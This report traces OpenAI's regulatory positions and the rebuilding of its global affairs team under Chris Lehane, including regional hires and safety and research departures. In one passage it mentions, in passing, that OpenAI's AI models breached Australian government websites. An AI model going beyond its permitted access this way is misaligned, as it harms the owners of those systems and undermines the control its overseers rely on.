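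OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois bill is harder to fit into this account, because the bill added compulsory audits by outside parties. Calvin, who had reason to be suspicious, had expected the company to push for a version without audits. He told Politico that Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) now lists independent audits, published risk assessments and reports of serious incidents among the core elements he wants states to adopt. But like Kwon in 2024, he says that states should leave national security risks to federal experts.

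OpenAI has also come to accept something close to what Altman called disastrous. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners, then released them to the public after what it called a green light from the government. In September, Altman called the government's review of a later model, Astra, a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The review was voluntary, unlike the licensing system of 2023, but holding back a product until officials approve it is close to licensing.

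The same month, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objects that large developers already do everything OpenAI proposed, so the burden would fall on smaller competitors. Then, on 21 September, OpenAI called for the United States to lead an international coalition on AI standards (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Altman had already proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, assess risks and share the technology with countries that follow the rules. In his 2023 testimony, he also asked for international cooperation on safety and possibly intergovernmental oversight, but he now puts more emphasis on American leadership.

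These proposals do not fit the claim that Lehane turned OpenAI against regulation, since he wrote or promoted several of them. They fit much better with Stan's (2026) view, in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, that OpenAI consistently wants to help write the rules. OpenAI's 2022 paper to the EU also fits that view, and it came before anyone at the company had reason to consult Lehane. Stan also points out that while Lehane was promoting state laws, the super PAC funded by OpenAI's president was spending heavily to support a national framework that would override them.

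## How the policy team was rebuilt and who left

Lehane has staffed his department to deal with several legislatures at once, as it must to get similar laws through several large states. By the autumn of 2026, global affairs had separate managers for the American states, for groups of those states, and for large regions abroad.

### A department organised by territory

Ann O'Leary, who became vice president of global policy in January 2026, is the most senior person known to work under Lehane. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026) lists her earlier posts as chief of staff to Governor Newsom and policy adviser on Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. In 2021 she joined Jenner & Block to open its San Francisco office. The firm called her OpenAI job "newly created", although Lehane had received the same title in 2024. Presumably his promotion to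 chief global affairs officer left room for a policy head below him. Jenner & Block also disclosed that OpenAI was already a client, so the company may well have seen her work before hiring her.

The same month, OpenAI was advertising for someone to run its state-level policy work. According to OpenAI's *Head of U.S. State Policy and Partnerships* (2026), this person reports to the head of policy for the United States and Canada and manages a team that deals with governors, legislators and mayors. O'Leary's title suggests that the US and Canada head reports to her, but OpenAI has not said so. The company wanted at least 15 years' experience and a record of leading "high-stakes policy campaigns". The duties include supporting Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. Much of this reads like a job on a political campaign, the kind of work Lehane knows best.

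*OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reported three more state-policy hires, which an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed in September 2026. Jessica Schumer took charge of the Northeast. She had led Amazon's public policy work in New York, and before that was chief of staff of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. Her father, Chuck Schumer, leads the Senate Democrats. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives, came from Meta to cover the Southeast. Thomas MacLellan, who had more than twenty years' experience at security companies and the National Governors Association, took on state policy for cyber defence.

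Tom Duff Gordon heads OpenAI's policy work for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The crypto news site TokenPost reported his appointment in *Tom Duff Gordon Leaves Coinbase to Join OpenAI*, and a Coinbase spokesperson confirmed it by email. He had been Coinbase's vice president of international policy for nearly four years. With Lehane on Coinbase's board, the two men probably knew of each other, but who recruited Duff Gordon is not public. Sanghyun Lee, who had worked at Google for six years, took the equivalent job for Asia and the Pacific in April 2026 but did not stay long.

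Morgan Dwyer, head of policy operations, leads the development and coordination of OpenAI's public positions, according to *Morgan Dwyer Biography* (2025) from SERC, a systems engineering research centre. She was previously chief strategy officer of CHIPS for America, the Commerce Department programme that subsidises semiconductor factories, where she built a team of more than 50 people and directed the creation of a $39 billion investment portfolio.

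Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji also came from the Commerce Department, where he was chief economist under Biden. He had become OpenAI's chief economist by October 2024, within two months of Lehane's promotion. OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois told Lapowsky that Lehane had pushed to hire him. This is the clearest case of Lehane influencing an appointment outside ordinary lobbying.

Most of the new staff had worked in government, and several had then handled public policy for a large technology company. O'Leary, Schumer and Chatterji had all served prominent Democrats, as Lehane had, which makes Harvill-Childs useful to the department in a mostly Republican region. None is known for research on AI safety. But Makanju had a similar career, so OpenAI was already choosing such people before Lehane ran policy. The bigger change is that the new jobs are matched more closely to regional politics.

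### Policy work under other executives

Lehane does not control all of OpenAI's policy work. On 6 July 2026 Dean Ball joined the company to head Strategic Futures, a new team for frontier AI policy. Ball had worked in Donald Trump's White House, where he was a principal drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan, according to *OpenAI权力洗牌* (徐, 2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's personnel changes.

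Ball described the job in *That Untravell'd World*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. His team covers catastrophic risk, AI systems that improve themselves, effects on jobs, and relations between AI companies, governments and society. It works on both legislative proposals and OpenAI's internal rules. The team reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Ball lists global affairs among several separate teams it would work with. So Lehane now shares work on the policy questions closest to safety with Kwon, who was already a senior executive when Makanju ran policy.

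Some of OpenAI's government work also has its own leaders. George Osborne, a former British chancellor, joined in December 2025 to head OpenAI for Countries, which works with governments on AI infrastructure. Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, announced the appointment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025). In November 2026 OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former US Army secretary, to advise on national security. It's unclear to what extent either man reports to Lehane.

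### Departures from global affairs and communications

Of the departures, Sanghyun Lee's bears most directly on Lehane's department, and the least is known about it. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in October 2026 that Lee was leaving after six months. *OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says* (2026), carried by The Straits Times, reported that his reasons were not immediately clear. Lee did not respond to requests for comment, and OpenAI declined to comment.

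Lee left just after OpenAI apologised because its AI models had breached Australian government websites. His territory included Australia, along with Japan, Korea, India and Southeast Asia. The person who spoke to Bloomberg did not say that Lee resigned over the breach or that OpenAI blamed him for how the company handled it. Six months is a short stay for a regional head and suggests that something went wrong, but the cause could as easily have been a better offer elsewhere or a family matter as a quarrel with Lehane. Makanju's move to the OpenAI Foundation that spring appears to be the only other well documented departure from the company's senior policy staff.

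Hannah Wong, the head of communications, announced in December 2025 that she would leave at the end of January. She wrote that after nearly five years it was time "to step back and move into my next chapter", and she planned to spend time with her family before taking another job. Sam Altman and Fidji Simo, then head of OpenAI's applications business, said she had played "a defining role" in shaping how people understood the company, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's communication chief steps down*.

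None of them mentioned Lehane, though he took over her team. OpenAI originally planned for Lindsey Held Bolton, a communications vice president, to lead the team while Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, looked for a successor. Bolton may have managed the staff day to day while Lehane held the authority, or the plan may have changed.

Even if Lehane had wanted Wong's department, he did not keep it. OpenAI offered the job to Jill Hazelbaker in the spring of 2026, only months after Wong left, but she turned it down, according to *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (Forlini, 2026). When she accepted in November, OpenAI made her chief corporate affairs officer, reporting to Greg Brockman, the company's president, rather than to Lehane. Wong's explanation is therefore the best available, although executives who leave on good terms almost always give a similar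 one.

### Brundage and the AGI Readiness team

On 23 October 2024, less than eight weeks after Lehane took over policy, Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years. He had run the policy research team and then AGI Readiness, which studied how prepared the company and society were for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. His teams started the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and drove its first system cards, which are published accounts of a model's abilities and risks. In his last role, he advised OpenAI's executives and board.

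Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted to influence AI from outside the industry. He lacked time for research he thought important, and OpenAI's prominence and the many reviews of what it published made it hard for him to write about all the topics he cared about. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from companies with a financial interest in them. He had already told the executives and the board a good deal about what OpenAI needed to do. He could not say which of these reasons mattered most.

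Lapowsky quotes Brundage's remark that the publishing constraints "have become too much". In the full passage, which is milder, he wrote that some constraints were reasonable in industry and that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but that the constraints had become too much for him. He also encouraged people to work at OpenAI, while warning that neither it nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI.

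Others suspected that Brundage had left something out. In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) points out that OpenAI had narrowed Brundage's job over the years. Brundage had earlier lost some near-term policy research to Makanju and Lehane, and Meyer suggests that just losing his economists to Chatterji may have been the "final straw". Meyer also notes that early employees of fast-growing technology companies often find senior newcomers placed over their work. Brundage did not immediately respond to Meyer's request for comment. If Meyer is right, Makanju was partly responsible for his departure.

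The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, connects the timing with reports that OpenAI planned to restructure as a for-profit company. Brundage had worried about OpenAI's first for-profit arm in 2019, but then decided that it had enough safeguards. The newsletter also suggests that he may have kept his criticism gentle to avoid discouraging other safety-minded people from joining. This is plausible but very hard to test, because it treats his praise of the company as a sign of discontent.

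Brundage disagreed with one message that Lehane would later promote. He thought that a zero-sum race between democracies and autocracies made companies more likely to cut corners on safety and China more likely to attack Taiwan. Lehane argued in the agenda he published in January 2026 that the United States "must continue to outcompete China". But Altman, the chief executive, was already making similar arguments when Brundage left, so the disagreement was at least as much with him.

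Brundage and OpenAI evidently parted on good terms, at least publicly. A company spokesperson told Meyer that independent research would give Brundage "the opportunity to have an impact on a wider scale". OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to. Altman was among those who commented on drafts of Brundage's post.

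OpenAI dissolved Brundage's team when he left. Its economic research group, which Pamela Mishkin had led, moved under Chatterji, and the other members were spread among different teams. Brundage worked with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was building. According to 徐, OpenAI dissolved that team too in February 2026 and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. Achiam left that summer, around the time Ball arrived.

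徐 reports that many observers saw Ball replacing Achiam as political operators displacing idealistic safety researchers. This is partly right, since Ball's background is in policy institutes and government. But his team's subjects overlap a good deal with Brundage's, so OpenAI had not abandoned that work. Ball also says that nobody at OpenAI will approve or edit what he writes in his newsletter, a kind of freedom Brundage had found lacking. The arrangement covers his personal commentary, with exceptions for lawsuits and confidential plans, so it does not show that OpenAI has relaxed its rules for research published under its own name.

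The end of AGI Readiness led to at least one more resignation. A colleague who had worked closely with Brundage on policy research soon left OpenAI after almost three and a half years there. In a farewell message, the colleague cited Brundage's departure and the team's dissolution, and saw no place inside the company to continue that kind of work. The colleague also expressed unease about changes over the previous year, without naming Lehane or anyone else as responsible.

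### Cunningham and economic research

Tom Cunningham, one of the economists who moved to Chatterji's team, left OpenAI in September 2025. He had co-written research on how people use ChatGPT. WIRED reported that December that he had grown frustrated with limits on what the team could publish. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, his internal farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED's sources said that at least one other member of the team had also left in recent months.

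Cunningham has not made the complaint publicly. WIRED learned of his message from unnamed sources, and he declined to comment to Lapowsky. He now works at METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems. METR's page *Tom Cunningham* describes his research and former employers but not his reasons for leaving OpenAI.

Bourgeois defended the economics team's "rigorous analysis" to Lapowsky but did not discuss Cunningham's case. She explained Lehane's view that "pointing out challenges isn't enough" for a company that builds these systems, and that it should be first to the truth and also offer solutions. That aim is reasonable for a policy department, but it could make it hard for an economist to publish an unwelcome finding about jobs without a remedy.

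Of the named departures, Cunningham's is the easiest to connect with Lehane, because Cunningham complained about advocacy and Lehane had pushed to hire Chatterji, who took charge of the economists. But Chatterji was an established economist as well as a former official, and neither eWeek nor Lapowsky reports that Lehane stopped a particular paper or told the team what to conclude. Cunningham's message, as WIRED's sources described it, is good evidence that he thought advocacy was affecting the research, but much weaker evidence of who was responsible.

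### The claim that Lehane drove people out

The anonymous former employee who criticised the policy team over SB 1047 also told Lapowsky that Lehane's growing influence was part of the reason some safety-focused employees left. Lapowsky's article names nobody who left for this reason and quotes nobody else supporting the claim.

Lapowsky makes the claim just after mentioning the exits of Brundage and Cunningham, so a reader may take them as the examples, but neither fits very well. Brundage did not mention Lehane in his long explanation or in his message to colleagues. Cunningham was an economist, and his reported complaint was about publishing, not safety.

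Many of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers had also left before Lehane took over policy. By August 2024, around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Meyer. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team researching how to control superintelligent AI, left in May, only a few weeks after Lehane joined the staff, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Obsolete Newsletter cites a report in Fortune that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

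Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists the 2026 exits of safety leaders such as Johannes Heidecke, but they worked outside the policy team. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) links Heidecke's exit to a plan to put research and safety under one executive.

Still, the former employee claimed only that Lehane played a part in some decisions to leave, and that could easily be true. People often leave for several reasons and may not mention a powerful colleague in a farewell note. The most likely candidates are the employees who signed the open letter supporting SB 1047, because they had openly disagreed with the company's policy, but Lapowsky does not connect any of them with a later resignation. OpenAI did not directly deny the claim. Bourgeois said the company valued technical input in forming its policy positions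 and continued to rely on it, which doesn't address whether the people who gave that input were leaving because of Lehane.
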